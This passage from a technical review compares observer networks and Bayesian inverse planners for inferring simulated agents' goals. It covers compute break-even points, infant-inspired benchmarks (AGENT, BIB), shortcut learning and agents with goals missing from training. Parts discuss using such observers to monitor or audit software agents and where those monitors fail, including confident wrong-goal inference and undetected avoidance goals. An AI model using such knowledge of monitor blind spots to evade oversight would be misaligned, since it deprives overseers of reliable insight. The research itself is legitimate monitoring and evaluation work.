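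The times also leave out training. For each domain, Chiari and colleagues generated 55,000 training examples with a planner and ran 30 trials to choose the network's settings, but they don't report how long this took. Much less data wouldn't have been enough. In a domain about scheduling satellites, training on a fifth of the examples gave accuracy below 40 per cent, while the full set gave 72 to 94 per cent, depending on how much of the plan the network received. Doubling the full set improved accuracy only slightly.

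### The break-even point

A network becomes the cheaper choice once its savings per query add up to the cost of preparing it:

N = (C_population + C_training) / (c_planning − c_network).

N is the number of queries at which the network and planning have used the same total compute. C_population is the compute used to produce and record the agents, C_training is the compute used to train the observer, and c_planning and c_network are the compute each method uses per query. If planning uses no more compute per query than a pass through the network, the network always uses more in total.

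GRNet's measured saving is 1.16 − 0.06, or 1.10 seconds per query. Its preparation time has to be assumed. If each training example took one second of planning and each of the 30 trials took an hour, preparation would take 163,000 seconds, and GRNet would need about 148,000 queries to save that much time. Compared with a method that takes 54 seconds per query, like Ramírez and Geffner's with 10 goals and 10 actions, it would need only about 3,000. Whether a network saves time overall can therefore depend on whether it is compared with an old planner or a recent one.

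ToMnet's figures require more guesswork. If one machine with 16 processors trains an agent at 1,000 steps per second, ten billion steps of agent training take about 10 million seconds, or nearly four months. If ToMnet trains at ten batches per second, its own training takes 200,000 seconds, a little over two days. The break-even points in the table also assume that one ToMnet query takes 0.01 seconds. They use two measured planning times, 0.86 seconds for SIPS in the gem task and 0.08 seconds for the 2024 version in the block task. Neither time was measured in ToMnet's mazes, so the break-even points are only rough estimates.

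| Preparation needed | Planning takes 0.86 s per query | Planning takes 0.08 s per query |
|---|---|---|
| Train the agents and the observer | 12 million queries | 146 million queries |
| Train only the observer | 240,000 queries | 2.9 million queries |

Whether the agents already exist makes about a fiftyfold difference. A developer that has kept copies of its agents from earlier work can train an observer with fairly little computing, but someone who has to train a population for this purpose would need an enormous number of queries to make up for the computing used in training. An observer built on a general-purpose language model needs no such population, though each query then goes through a much larger network. The calculation treats a second on a 16-processor machine as equal to a second on a laptop, which makes the network look more efficient than it is.

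In some of ToMnet's own experiments, the network probably never saves enough computation at inference to make up for its training. When agents see the whole maze, value iteration covers only 121 squares and five actions. Fifty rounds of updates for four possible goals take about 120,000 value calculations. One typical layer of ToMnet's prediction net takes about 1.1 million multiplications, assuming the usual three-by-three filters, and the net has more than five layers. Exact inverse planning is therefore likely to need less computation and be more accurate in these experiments. The case for a network is stronger when agents have memory and a limited view, because an explicit observer would also have to consider the many beliefs each agent might have about the maze.

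The observer needs retraining when the agents or their environment change too much, so N should count only the queries made before then. That may be far fewer than the number made over the whole project. GRNet, for example, can handle new starting positions and new combinations of familiar facts, but Chiari and colleagues say that it can't handle actions or facts missing from its training data.

### When speed matters

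In live monitoring, an answer that arrives too late is useless, regardless of the total computation required. SIPS takes 0.70 seconds per step in the gem task, so it can keep up with an agent that acts once a second but not one that acts ten times a second. In the intrusion task, it needed more than six minutes just to start, by which time an attack might be over. GRNet takes 0.06 seconds per answer, which would allow about 16 answers a second.

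Checking 1,000 agents once a second would keep about 1,160 processors busy with the landmark method and about 60 with GRNet. At that rate, a monitor would make 148,000 queries in under three minutes, so the computation spent preparing the network would hardly matter.

For a single audit, it makes more sense to use the extra computation for a more accurate explicit method, because training a population of agents would take far longer than the audit itself. Suppose an auditor wants to check one agent's goal from 1,000 recorded episodes of 20 steps each. At 0.86 seconds per step, SIPS would finish in under five hours on one laptop, and the slower method that replans for every goal would take less than a day. The auditor could also divide the episodes among several machines.

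## Accuracy against inverse planning when the situation changes

Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, object that tests like ToMnet's, which draw training and test episodes from the same distribution, make it hard to tell how abstract or flexible an observer's knowledge is. A network may have learned that agents pursue particular objects, or only that agents in similar mazes tend to end up in certain places. A test can distinguish these possibilities only if it changes the situation so that they lead to different predictions.

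Researchers have tested both observer networks and inverse planners on two 2021 benchmarks that make changes of this kind. In a 2023 review of the field, Mao and colleagues found little work comparing the two approaches, though researchers have since measured networks against a near-optimal Bayesian reference in a 2026 study.

### Violation of expectation

Both benchmarks use a method from research on infants, who can't report what they expect but tend to look longer at events that surprise them. In an experiment Woodward published in 1998, infants of five and nine months repeatedly saw a hand reach left for a ball and ignore a bear on the right. The toys then changed places. The infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball, although reaching left was the familiar movement. They seem to have expected the hand to reach for the same toy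 rather than to the same place.

In the benchmarks, an observer first watches one or more familiarisation videos in which an agent behaves consistently. It then watches two test videos, one plausible given the agent's earlier behaviour and one implausible. The observer passes if it finds the implausible video more surprising, and guessing would score 50 per cent. The training data contain only plausible outcomes, so a network can't learn from them what implausible ones look like.

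For the networks, surprise here means prediction error, such as the distance between the predicted path and the agent's actual path, rather than the negative log probability used in ToMnet's action loss. The score depends only on which of the two errors is larger, so an observer that slightly favours the right outcome scores as well as one that is certain. A high score therefore doesn't establish that an observer's probabilities are accurate. A score near 50 per cent is easier to interpret, because it means that the familiarisation videos did not reliably shift the predictions even slightly towards the right outcome.

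### AGENT

*AGENT*, the benchmark that introduced ToMnet-G, consists of 8,400 short 3D animations. A sphere, cone or cube moves towards objects in a scene with obstacles such as walls, ramps, platforms and gaps. There are four scenarios:

- In goal preferences, the agent always chooses the same one of two objects. It should choose that object again in a new layout.
- In action efficiency, the agent gets past an obstacle to reach an object. When the obstacle disappears or changes, the agent should take the more efficient route that has opened up.
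- In unobserved constraints, the agent makes a detour that a screen partly hides. When the screen falls, it should reveal an obstacle that explains the detour.
- In cost–reward trade-offs, the agent crosses an obstacle of medium difficulty to reach one object but gives up at a similar obstacle when the other object is behind it. When both are available, it should choose the one it made more effort for.

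Three hundred people rated how surprising they found a sample of the test videos. The average of ten people's ratings put every pair in the right order, and a single person's ratings were right 91 per cent of the time.

The inverse planner, BIPaCK (Bayesian Inverse Planning and Core Knowledge), works as follows:

1. Rebuild the scene in a physics simulator, with blocks for the obstacles and spheres for the agent and the objects.
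2. Propose values for the physical quantities, such as gravity and friction, and for the agent's own parameters. These are a reward for each object and a set of weights for how costly the agent finds it to exert force.
3. Use a planner to find the path with the highest reward minus effort under those values.
4. Compare this path, Γ̂, with the observed path, Γ, and give the proposed values a likelihood of exp(−β D(Γ, Γ̂)), where D is the distance between the two paths.
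5. Use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the proposed values, first on all the training videos and then on the familiarisation videos of the agent in question.
6. Measure surprise as the distance between the predicted path and the one in the test video, averaged over the remaining possibilities.

This method compares whole paths by their shape, whereas the Boltzmann calculation compares single actions by their value. The parameter β has a similar role, since a higher value makes deviations from the best path less likely.

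ToMnet-G receives the same familiarisation videos and predicts the agent's path in the test. In the results below, both observers were given the exact position, size and colour of everything in the scene, so errors in perception can't explain the difference between them. Each scenario has two to five types of trial, and the researchers tested both observers on types included in training, on a type left out of training, and on a whole scenario left out of training.

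| Left out of training | Observer | Preferences | Efficiency | Unobserved constraints | Cost–reward | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ToMnet-G | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Nothing | BIPaCK | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| The type tested | ToMnet-G | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| The type tested | BIPaCK | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| The scenario tested | ToMnet-G | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
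| The scenario tested | BIPaCK | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

On types it had seen in training, the network was 6 points behind the planner and about as accurate as a single person. When a type was missing from training, it was 29 points behind. Oddly, the network did better with a whole scenario missing than with a single type missing, probably because the researchers trained a separate network for each scenario in the single-type test, so each network had much less data.

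The overall score on familiar types also overstates the network's ability. In two of the four types of preference trial (1.2 and 1.4), the object the agent likes less is harder to reach in the test video. An observer can get these trials right by predicting that the agent will avoid the harder obstacle, without using the familiarisation video. ToMnet-G scored 1.00 on both types. In types 1.1 and 1.3, both objects take the same effort to reach, so the agent's earlier choices are the only guide. Here ToMnet-G scored 0.57 and 0.67, even though it had trained on these types, while BIPaCK scored 0.97 and 1.00. An observer that used only the obstacle cue and guessed on the other trials would average 0.75 if the four types were equally common. ToMnet-G's 0.84 on preferences is therefore weak evidence that it had learned to infer them.

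ToMnet-G also failed on one type of efficiency trial when that type was missing from training. In these trials, the agent in the implausible video passes straight through a solid wall. ToMnet-G scored 0.05, so it almost always rated the path through the wall as less surprising than the path around it. In the other types, the obstacle has been removed, moved aside, shrunk or given an opening, so a straighter path than before is always the right prediction. The network probably learned to predict straighter paths whether or not a wall is in the way. BIPaCK scored 1.00 on the same trials because its simulator doesn't let the agent pass through walls.

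BIPaCK did worst on trials where the obstacle had become smaller, scoring 0.85 with full training and 0.75 with the scenario left out. It lost accuracy because it sometimes predicted that the agent would go round a wall that the agent jumped over. From the training videos, it had wrongly estimated how much effort jumping takes. The familiarisation videos partly corrected this estimate, and without that correction the score would have been another 10 to 15 points lower.

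### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Gandhi and colleagues use flat mazes seen from above, with simple coloured shapes as agents and objects. Each episode has eight familiarisation trials and a test. The benchmark has a single fixed division into training and test tasks, and an observer has to combine what it learned in different training tasks to pass the tests. There are 28,000 training episodes of four kinds:

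- an agent walks through a maze to the only object in it (10,000 episodes)
- two objects are right next to the agent, which always picks the same one (10,000)
- there is one object nearby, and a new agent replaces the original one partway through (4,000)
- a green barrier encloses the agent, which uses a key to remove it and then goes to an object (4,000).

An observer can learn about navigation from some training episodes and about preferences from others, but only the tests have an agent cross a maze to reach the object it prefers.

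In the preference test, the agent goes to the same one of two objects eight times, and that object is always in roughly the same place. The objects then swap places, as in Woodward's experiment. In the multi-agent test, either the familiar agent or a newcomer goes to the object that the familiar agent had ignored. This should be more surprising when the familiar agent does it. In the inaccessible-goal test, an agent goes to the object it likes less, either because walls enclose its favourite or for no apparent reason.

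The efficiency tests move or remove a wall that the agent used to walk around, and check whether the observer expects the shortest route. One test also includes an irrational agent that made the same detours when no wall was in its way. The observer should then find a pointless detour more surprising from the agent that used to be efficient. In the instrumental tests, an agent that has always fetched a key to remove a green barrier should fetch it again only if the barrier still blocks its way to the object.

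Gandhi and colleagues tested three networks with designs inspired by ToMnet. Two predicted the agent's next action and the third predicted the next frame of the video. All three learned the training tasks, but on the preference test they scored 26, 48 and 48 per cent. In about 70 per cent of trials, the two that scored 48 predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object, whatever it had chosen before. The network that scored 26 had learned where the agent usually went instead of which object it chose. Its predictions were therefore wrong whenever the objects swapped places, and it did much worse than guessing.

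The networks had succeeded on the training version of the preference task, in which the objects were beside the agent and the recordings were short. In the tests they failed, the agent had to walk some distance, which made the recordings longer. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that the networks' encoders may not have processed these longer recordings well. If so, the networks may have been able to represent a preference but unable to extract it from unfamiliar input.

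### A hierarchical Bayesian observer

Gandhi and colleagues did not test an inverse planner, and they noted that the method used on AGENT would need information that their benchmark did not supply. Tan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) supplied that information by hand in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, and their model scored 99.7 per cent on the preference test.

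It is called hierarchical because it infers an agent's lasting traits as well as its goal in each trial. The traits are a preference θ, which gives the probability that the agent will choose each object, and an efficiency β, the rationality parameter of the Boltzmann formula. It starts with a prior for each trait and updates it with evidence from the eight familiarisation trials.

The prior over θ is a Dirichlet distribution with α = 1, so to begin with every possible preference is equally likely. If an agent has chosen object g in n_g of n trials, and there are G objects, then

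P(next goal is g) = (n_g + 1) / (n + G).

This is the formula for the random agents in ToMnet's simplest experiment, with objects in place of actions. After an agent has gone for the blue object eight times and never for the red one, the probability of blue is 9/10. For an agent the observer hasn't seen before, it is 1/2. If walls enclose the blue object, the model removes it from the list and rescales the rest, so the probability of red becomes 1.

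One of the model's measures of surprise is how far these probabilities move during the test video. If the agent goes for blue as expected, the probability of blue rises from 0.9 to nearly 1, a movement of about 0.1. If it goes for red, the probability of red rises from 0.1 to nearly 1, a movement of about 0.9. A newcomer that goes for red produces a movement of 0.5, and an agent that goes for red because it can't reach blue produces none. Ranking the videos by this movement gives the right order in the preference, multi-agent and inaccessible-goal tests.

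The prior over β is an inverse-gamma distribution, which mildly favours efficient agents over random ones. To keep the calculation fast, Tan and colleagues allow only five values of β between 0.2 and 0.8. On the line from the earlier example, an agent with β = 0.8 steps towards its goal with probability 0.83, and one with β = 0.2 does so with probability 0.60. Ten steps in a row towards the goal therefore multiply the odds of β = 0.8 against β = 0.2 by about 27, and each step away divides them by 2.4. After eight trials full of detours, the model predicts more detours, so another one does not count as surprising.

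The model also measures how far its estimate of β moves and how poorly it explains the observations as a whole. It converts each of the three measures into a plausibility between 0 and 1 and multiplies the results, so a video that is implausible in any one respect gets a low score.

### The shortcut argument

ToMnet-G's obstacle cue and the other networks' preference for the nearer object are shortcuts, simple rules that earn a high score without the reasoning the test was meant to require. In *Mind the Gap*, Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) argue that shortcuts threaten most research on theory of mind in neural networks. No task strictly requires reasoning about minds, so researchers choose tasks that seem to them to require it. But training rewards only the score, so a network can instead learn a simpler rule that scores just as well, even if every person who did the task would think about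 what the other agent wants or sees.

Aru and colleagues' main example is a simulated animal that should take food only when a dominant rival can't see it. The animal could succeed by taking the rival's point of view, or just by reacting to how far away the rival is and which way it faces. They list ToMnet's false-belief experiment among the tasks that a network might solve with a similar shortcut, based on positions and distances. This resembles the modest explanation given earlier, that ToMnet had learned to give little weight to distant objects. They add that they have not shown that any of the networks on their list used a shortcut.

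Minimising surprise does not prevent this, because two rules that make the same predictions on every training example have the same loss. More examples of the same kind won't help. The training set needs examples on which the rules make different predictions. A few hundred may not be enough, since ToMnet-G did badly on preference types 1.1 and 1.3 even after training on examples of both.

Results on AGENT and BIB confirm part of this suspicion, because both benchmarks include trials where the shortcut and the intended reasoning lead to different answers. Neither benchmark tests beliefs, so they don't settle the question for ToMnet's false-belief experiment. *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* extends the infant-based approach to beliefs and relationships between agents, and reports that AI systems still fall short of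 infants' social knowledge.

Larger models have the same problem. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* examined theory-of-mind data sets for training foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. On some tasks, spurious correlations were enough for up to 99 per cent accuracy. Questions about beliefs were especially vulnerable, and questions about intentions less so, because a model can often answer belief questions just by tracking the state of the scene.

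Aru and colleagues recommend looking inside the network. Researchers can train a simple classifier to find out whether part of the network represents, for example, what another agent can see, and then disable that part. If the network still does the task, it didn't need the representation. They also point out that people and chimpanzees probably use shortcuts too, so a network that uses one may still resemble a human observer. For predicting an unfamiliar agent, though, it matters more whether the shortcut still works when the situation changes.

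### What the planners were given

The Bayesian models were given a lot of information in advance. BIPaCK included a physics simulator and a planner, and it assumed that every goal is an object. Tan and colleagues gave their model the exact state of the maze, the rules for moving and for using keys, the cost of each step, and the rule that agents give up on objects they can't reach. They also adjusted its plausibility scores on 220 artificial episodes that included implausible behaviour, a kind of behaviour the networks never saw in training. For these reasons, Bortoletto and colleagues declined to compare their network, IRENE, with Tan and colleagues' model.

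The knowledge that goals are objects and that walls stop agents, which the networks had to learn from examples, probably accounts for most of the gap. Access to exact object states can't explain it, since ToMnet-G and IRENE had that access too, and IRENE still scored at chance on the preference test. The adjustment on artificial episodes seems less important, since it set only six numbers, and the movements of 0.1 and 0.9 calculated above should put most preference pairs in the right order without it.

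They also had few training examples. ToMnet-G trained on 1,920 trials, while the original ToMnet trained on 32 million examples. *AGENT* concludes that training from scratch on its data isn't enough, and suggests building in more knowledge or training first on a wider variety of scenes. The comparison is strong evidence that built-in knowledge of planning works better than learning from a small amount of data when the situation changes, but it doesn't show how a network would do with thousands of times as much varied data.

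Tan and colleagues agree with the old objection that someone has to write the planner's model by hand. BIPaCK also needs an accurate 3D reconstruction of the scene, which may not be available outside a simulation. This is less of an obstacle for software agents, because the developer often has the simulator in which the agent trained.

### Later networks

Nobody seems to have improved on ToMnet-G's scores on AGENT. Bortoletto and colleagues found it extremely difficult to rebuild ToMnet-G from the published description without the code. As of late 2023, they knew of no other group that had tested a model on the benchmark. The figures of 0.90, 0.65 and 0.71 therefore come from a single implementation.

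Later networks have made more progress on BIB. Hein and Diepold (2023), in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, tested a transformer that works directly on video, and IRENE followed in 2024. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each observer put in the right order, with the range for the three original networks in the first column.

| Test | Original networks | Video transformer | IRENE | Bayesian model |
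|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 26.3–48.3 | 80.8 | 48.5 | 99.7 |
| Multi-agent | 48.2–50.3 | 49.2 | 74.9 | 99.2 |
| Inaccessible goal | 74.0–81.6 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 99.7 |
| Efficiency: old detour | 92.8–99.2 | 97.5 | 98.1 | 94.9 |
| Efficiency: equally long trip | 99.1–99.9 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 97.2 |
| Efficiency: irrational agent | 50.1–73.8 | 34.1 | 85.7 | 96.6 |
| Key: no barrier | 98.8–99.7 | 97.9 | 78.4 | 98.8 |
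| Key: irrelevant barrier | 55.2–78.2 | 91.9 | 52.4 | 97.0 |
| Key: blocking barrier | 47.1–62.9 | 64.2 | 83.5 | 99.7 |

The video transformer scored 81 per cent on preference, so a network can pass this test without a built-in planner or a list of objects. IRENE did much better than earlier networks on irrational agents and blocking barriers. But each network is close to chance, or below it, on two of the nine tests, while the Bayesian model scores at least 94 per cent on every test. The networks are slightly better than the Bayesian model at predicting shortest routes, perhaps because it rounds the agents' smooth movements to squares on a grid.

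Hein and Diepold also looked at how their network reached its answers, and found that it had picked up several quirks of the training data. In training, the key is always next to the agent. It is usually far away in the tests, but in 47 per cent of cases the network still predicted, at least in part, that the agent's first step would take it to the key. The network also often predicted that the green barrier would vanish by the end of the episode, even though nobody had used the key, because in training the barrier had always gone by then. Despite these errors, it scored well on two of the three key tests. When a newcomer appeared, the network redrew it as the familiar agent in 28 per cent of cases, which helps to explain why it failed the multi-agent test.

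Its performance was almost the same with one familiarisation trial as with eight. For the Bayesian model, the probability that an agent will choose the same object again is 0.67 after one trial and 0.9 after eight. Both are above a half, so the model correctly ranks the same object as the more likely choice in either case, and the benchmark can't measure whether an observer becomes more confident with more evidence. This would matter a lot with agents that sometimes change their minds.

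Hein and Diepold carried out the first half of the check that Aru and colleagues recommend. They trained simple linear models to read the positions of agents, goals, keys and locks from the network's activations, and found that the activations encoded all of them to some degree. They did not disable those parts of the network. Instead, they left out pieces of the input and found that the network's predictions in the preference test often depended most on the agent's final steps, which are at least relevant to its preference because they show which object it chose.

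IRENE's results include a clear case of a shortcut raising the average score. When Bortoletto and colleagues left out the training episodes with keys and barriers, IRENE's average on the three tests involving keys rose from 71.5 to 80.4. In two of those tests, the agent should go straight to the object, so a network that ignores barriers does well. Judging by the reported scores, accuracy on the third, where the barrier matters, fell from 83.5 to about 64. Training on the preference episodes did not improve accuracy on the preference test.

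IRENE did much better on the multi-agent test than on the preference test, which is odd because an observer shouldn't be able to attach a preference to an agent without recognising the preference. One possible explanation is that the objects' positions vary widely in the multi-agent episodes but are roughly fixed in the preference episodes. IRENE may recognise a preferred object when its position varies but confuse the object with its position when it stays in roughly the same place.

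Infants' expectations sometimes differ from the answers the benchmark counts as correct. In the tests that Hein and Diepold cite, infants expected efficient movement even from agents that had been inefficient, so the video transformer, which scored 34 per cent on irrational agents, is closer to infants' behaviour than the Bayesian model, which scored 97 per cent. The Bayesian model's answer is more useful for predicting artificial agents, because an agent that has made pointless detours eight times will probably make another.

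### From scripted agents to trained ones

All the agents in these benchmarks are scripted. AGENT builds each path from predefined waypoints and movements such as walking, jumping and climbing. In BIB, the rational agents take an efficient route around walls, and the irrational ones take the same detours when there are no walls in the way.

The networks' failures probably matter for trained agents too. ToMnet-G and the early BIB networks could not predict perfectly consistent agents when familiar elements appeared in new combinations. Trained agents are usually less consistent, and training gives them habits that an observer must separate from their goals. If a network has learned from scripted agents to predict that the nearer object is the goal, there is no obvious reason why it would stop doing so with trained agents.

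The planners' success carries over less easily to trained agents, which often don't fit the assumptions of inverse planning, as ToMnet's wall followers showed. Scripted agents that are built to want objects and take efficient routes do fit them. Inferring each agent's efficiency, as Tan and colleagues' model does, wouldn't help much, because the model would probably class the wall followers as erratic even though their movements were quite predictable.

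Assuming that goals are objects is even riskier. The CoinRun agents ran to the end of the level even when the coin was elsewhere, so an inverse planner that counts only objects as possible goals would confidently predict the coin and be wrong. If its list of possible goals also included the right-hand end of the level, the planner would rightly remain uncertain, because the training levels would fit both goals about equally well. The network that scored 26 per cent on the preference test because it predicted that agents would return to the same place would have predicted correctly here.

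## Agents whose goals were missing from the training population

The tests described so far changed the mazes, the partners and the positions of objects, but the agents nearly always wanted something that agents in the training population had wanted. An agent can differ from that population in four ways. It may have a new mix of familiar preferences, or it may pursue an object or place that no training agent pursued. It may also have a different kind of goal, such as avoiding something, or no stable goal. An observer network produces a prediction in all four cases, and the form of the output doesn't show which case applies.

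### A new mix of known preferences

In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering and colleagues tested the mildest case. Their simulated pedestrians walk to 24 destinations, which fall into six kinds of activity, such as getting food or attending a class. Each pedestrian has its own probabilities for the six activities and for the places within each. The observer trained on 2,040 walks by 15 pedestrians. It then predicted the destinations of new pedestrians, whose preferences had been drawn separately, using some of their earlier walks.

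Halfway through a walk, the observer named the right destination 36.3 per cent of the time for familiar pedestrians and 36.1 per cent for new ones. With the whole walk, the figures were 55.6 and 56.9 per cent. The new mixes seem to have hardly reduced its accuracy. However, an inverse planner tested on the same walks scored 34.8 per cent on familiar pedestrians and 40.4 per cent on new ones at the halfway point. The new pedestrians may therefore have been a little easier to predict, which could have hidden a drop of a few points in the observer's accuracy.

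A network can predict the behaviour of an agent with a new mix of preferences because the mix comes from a distribution the network has learned, and the agent's past episodes show roughly what the mix is. Predictions should be less accurate for mixes that were rare in training. Nearly all of ToMnet's planning agents had a single favourite object, so after one episode in which an agent chose the pink object, the right prediction for that population was that it would choose pink again. An agent that liked pink and blue equally would choose whichever was nearer, so this prediction would be wrong about half the time.

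### A new object or place

ToMnet receives each kind of object on its own grid and has one consumption output for each kind. A fifth kind would have neither a grid nor an output, so an agent that wanted it would appear to cross the maze to an empty square. The consumption head could give all four known objects a low probability, since its outputs don't have to add up to 1. But it learned to do this for agents that ran out of time, and it might not do the same for an agent that wanted a fifth kind of object.

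This isn't possible for networks whose goal probabilities must add up to 1. Doering and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't learn goals outside its predefined set. If a pedestrian headed somewhere other than the 24 places in the set, the network would still divide all the probability among those 24. Most research on goal recognition assumes a closed list of this kind, according to *GRAIL* (2026), which leaves unknown goals to future work.

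The line example shows how confident the observer can be in the wrong goal. The agent starts at 0 and wants C, at −6. The observer considers only A, at −3, and B, at +3, and reaching A does not end the episode. As before, β is 1 and the two goals have equal priors. The table covers the agent's walk straight to C. The last column shows the probability of C if the observer also considers C, with a prior of one third for each goal.

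| Step | Probability of A (only A and B listed) | Surprise at the step (nats) | Probability of C (if listed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to −1 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| −1 to −2 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| −2 to −3 | 0.998 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| −3 to −4 | 0.999 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| −4 to −5 | 0.999 | 2.13 | 0.93 |
| −5 to −6 | 0.999 | 2.13 | 0.99 |

After three steps, A has a probability of 0.998. The agent then walks past A. An agent that wants A but has to move does equally well stepping left or right, while an agent that wants B would probably step right, so this step left slightly raises the probability of A. From −4 onwards, each step left takes the agent further from both listed goals and is equally unlikely under either, so the posterior doesn't change.

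Once the observer is sure of a goal, the surprise is 0.13 nats for a step towards it and 2.13 nats for a step away. Recording the surprise therefore gives a warning that people would miss if they looked only at the most probable goal, which remains A with near certainty.

The warning comes late and isn't conclusive. Nothing looks wrong during the first three steps, although A would have had a probability of only 0.5 if C had been on the list. An agent that wants A also steps away from it 12 per cent of the time, so it takes two such steps in a row with a probability of about 1 in 70. With 1,000 agents to monitor, an alarm that went off after two bad steps would keep producing false alarms. Averaging the observer's loss over more steps is safer. When an agent is heading for A, a confident observer's loss averages 0.37 nats a step, so a run of steps at around 2 nats soon stands out.

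A network trained on agents whose goal is A or B should make much the same predictions near A, because some of its training agents will have strayed a step or two past A. Further past A, it has few or no training examples, so its predictions depend on how it extrapolates.

### Adding the missing goal

Inverse planning also uses a fixed list of goals, and if the list contains only A and B, it makes the same mistake as in the table. If someone adds C by hand, however, the same planner gives C a probability of 0.99 by the end of the walk, with no retraining. ToMnet would need another training run on a population that included agents that want C, and probably a new output. For either observer, somebody must first think of C, or another system must propose it, for instance as a short program.

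The networks described earlier that take the goal as an input narrow this gap, and Shamir and Mirsky (2025), in *GRAML*, narrowed it in another way. Their network learns to judge whether two recordings lead to the same goal. Two copies of an LSTM with identical weights each turn one recording into a vector, and the similarity of the recordings is

similarity = exp(−Σ |v₁ᵢ − v₂ᵢ|),

where v₁ and v₂ are the two vectors and the sum runs over their entries. Training pushes the similarity towards 1 for pairs with the same goal and towards 0 for other pairs. To add a goal, a user supplies one recording of an agent reaching it. The observer compares a new agent's behaviour with the example for each goal and returns the goal with the most similar one.

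Shamir and Mirsky compared GRAML with recognisers that train a new policy for every goal. In two families of mazes, those recognisers hadn't finished adapting to a new set of goals after two hours, while GRAML needed only the example recordings. GRAML was often somewhat less accurate. Given the first half of an agent's path, it identified 44 per cent of goals in one family and 63 per cent in the other, compared with 51 and 71 per cent for the other recognisers. Given the first 70 per cent, it was 3 percentage points less accurate in one family and 1 point more accurate in the other.

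This is an improvement for a user who knows what the new goal is, but it doesn't help with a goal the user doesn't suspect, because the method always returns the nearest goal on the list. Very low similarity to every example might be a sign that the goal isn't on the list, but Shamir and Mirsky did not test this.

### Goals of a new kind

Some goals aren't destinations. Suppose the agent on the line wants to stay near 0, and it alternates between a step left and a step right. The probability of A then alternates between 0.88 and 0.5. Neither A nor B is the agent's goal, but these probabilities look like reasonable uncertainty between the two. The surprise is again a better sign that the goal was missing from training, since it averages 1.13 nats a step, three times the average for an agent that wants A.

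Avoidance can be much harder to notice. In a maze like ToMnet's with four objects, an agent might take the nearest object that isn't pink. If each object is equally likely to be the nearest, then in three-quarters of mazes this agent behaves just like one that always takes the nearest object. The chance that four past episodes show no difference is 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. In that case, an observer network trained on agents that always take the nearest object, as ToMnet was in one experiment, would predict that this agent will do the same, and would be wrong whenever the nearest object is pink.

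To predict the behaviour of an agent with a new goal, a network needs both an output that can express the prediction and relevant training experience. ToMnet's action head outputs only moves, so it could represent the right prediction for an agent that avoids something. But if no training agent avoided anything, training would not have taught the network which past behaviour goes with avoidance.

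Inverse planning is more flexible here because a planner can work with any reward function. A user can write "minus 1 for touching pink" as easily as "plus 1 for reaching blue". But if the user's list of candidate goals contains only destinations, inverse planning fails in the same way as the network.

### Behaviour without a stable goal

The observer also assigns a goal to an agent that moves at random. On the line, such an agent first reaches A or B after nine steps on average. At that moment, the observer gives a probability of 0.998 that the agent's goal is the one it has reached, regardless of the route, because opposite steps cancel out. If the agent took nine steps, the observer's surprise averaged 0.87 nats a step, which is worse than the 0.69 of an observer that always gave left and right equal probability.

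A network can learn to recognise aimless agents if its training population includes some, as the Overcooked observer's did. A network trained without them treats an aimless agent as an erratic version of a familiar kind, which leads to the problems of a wrong prior described earlier.

How often this case arises depends on how agents trained by reinforcement learning behave in unfamiliar situations. They might act erratically, or they might consistently pursue a goal that nobody intended.

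### What trained agents pursue in unfamiliar mazes

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) measured this for 298 agents, each with a different training history. Every agent learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in random mazes of 8 by 8 squares. Most then trained on a second object, and 190 of them had a worthless distracting object in the maze during at least part of their training.

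Brown and Young then offered each agent a choice between two objects. They used 24 objects, whose features included one colour and two shapes that had never marked a training goal. Each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs. They recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

Most agents had consistent preferences. For each agent, the researchers gave every object a score and assumed that the difference between two objects' scores determines how often the agent chooses one object over the other, as in the Boltzmann formula. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the object pairs predicted the preferred object in 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Training had not required this consistency. This is encouraging for inverse planning, which assumes something similar, though the agents typically didn't pursue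 most of the objects.

The agents' preferences often differed from what the last stage of training had rewarded. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and crosses attracted the agents most strongly. Agents kept their preferences from the first stage after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned little about the new features in the second goal.

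Brown and Young also built a method that predicts these preferences from the training history alone, without watching the agent. It represents an agent by ten numbers, w, and gives an object the value

v = φ · S w.

Here φ marks the object's colour and shape, and S is a table, shared by all the agents, of how strongly training on one feature affects the value of each feature. The agent chooses the first object, the second or neither with probabilities proportional to exp(v₁), exp(v₂) and 1. The method finds w by simulating training. If the maze contains only the goal, the method changes w in the direction Sᵀφ until the goal's value reaches 1/τ, where τ is a fitted constant. The second stage starts from the final w of the first stage, so early preferences can persist.

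For example, an agent trained only on red crosses might be offered a blue cross and a red ring. According to the fitted numbers, it should reach the cross first in 58 per cent of episodes, the ring first in 9 per cent and neither in 33 per cent.

The table gives the average divergence, in nats, between predicted and actual choices for training histories held out of the fit.

| Method | Divergence |
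|---|---|
| Full method | 0.153 |
| Ignoring the order of the two stages | 0.155 |
| Using only the last stage | 0.207 |
| Equal probability for each outcome | 0.368 |

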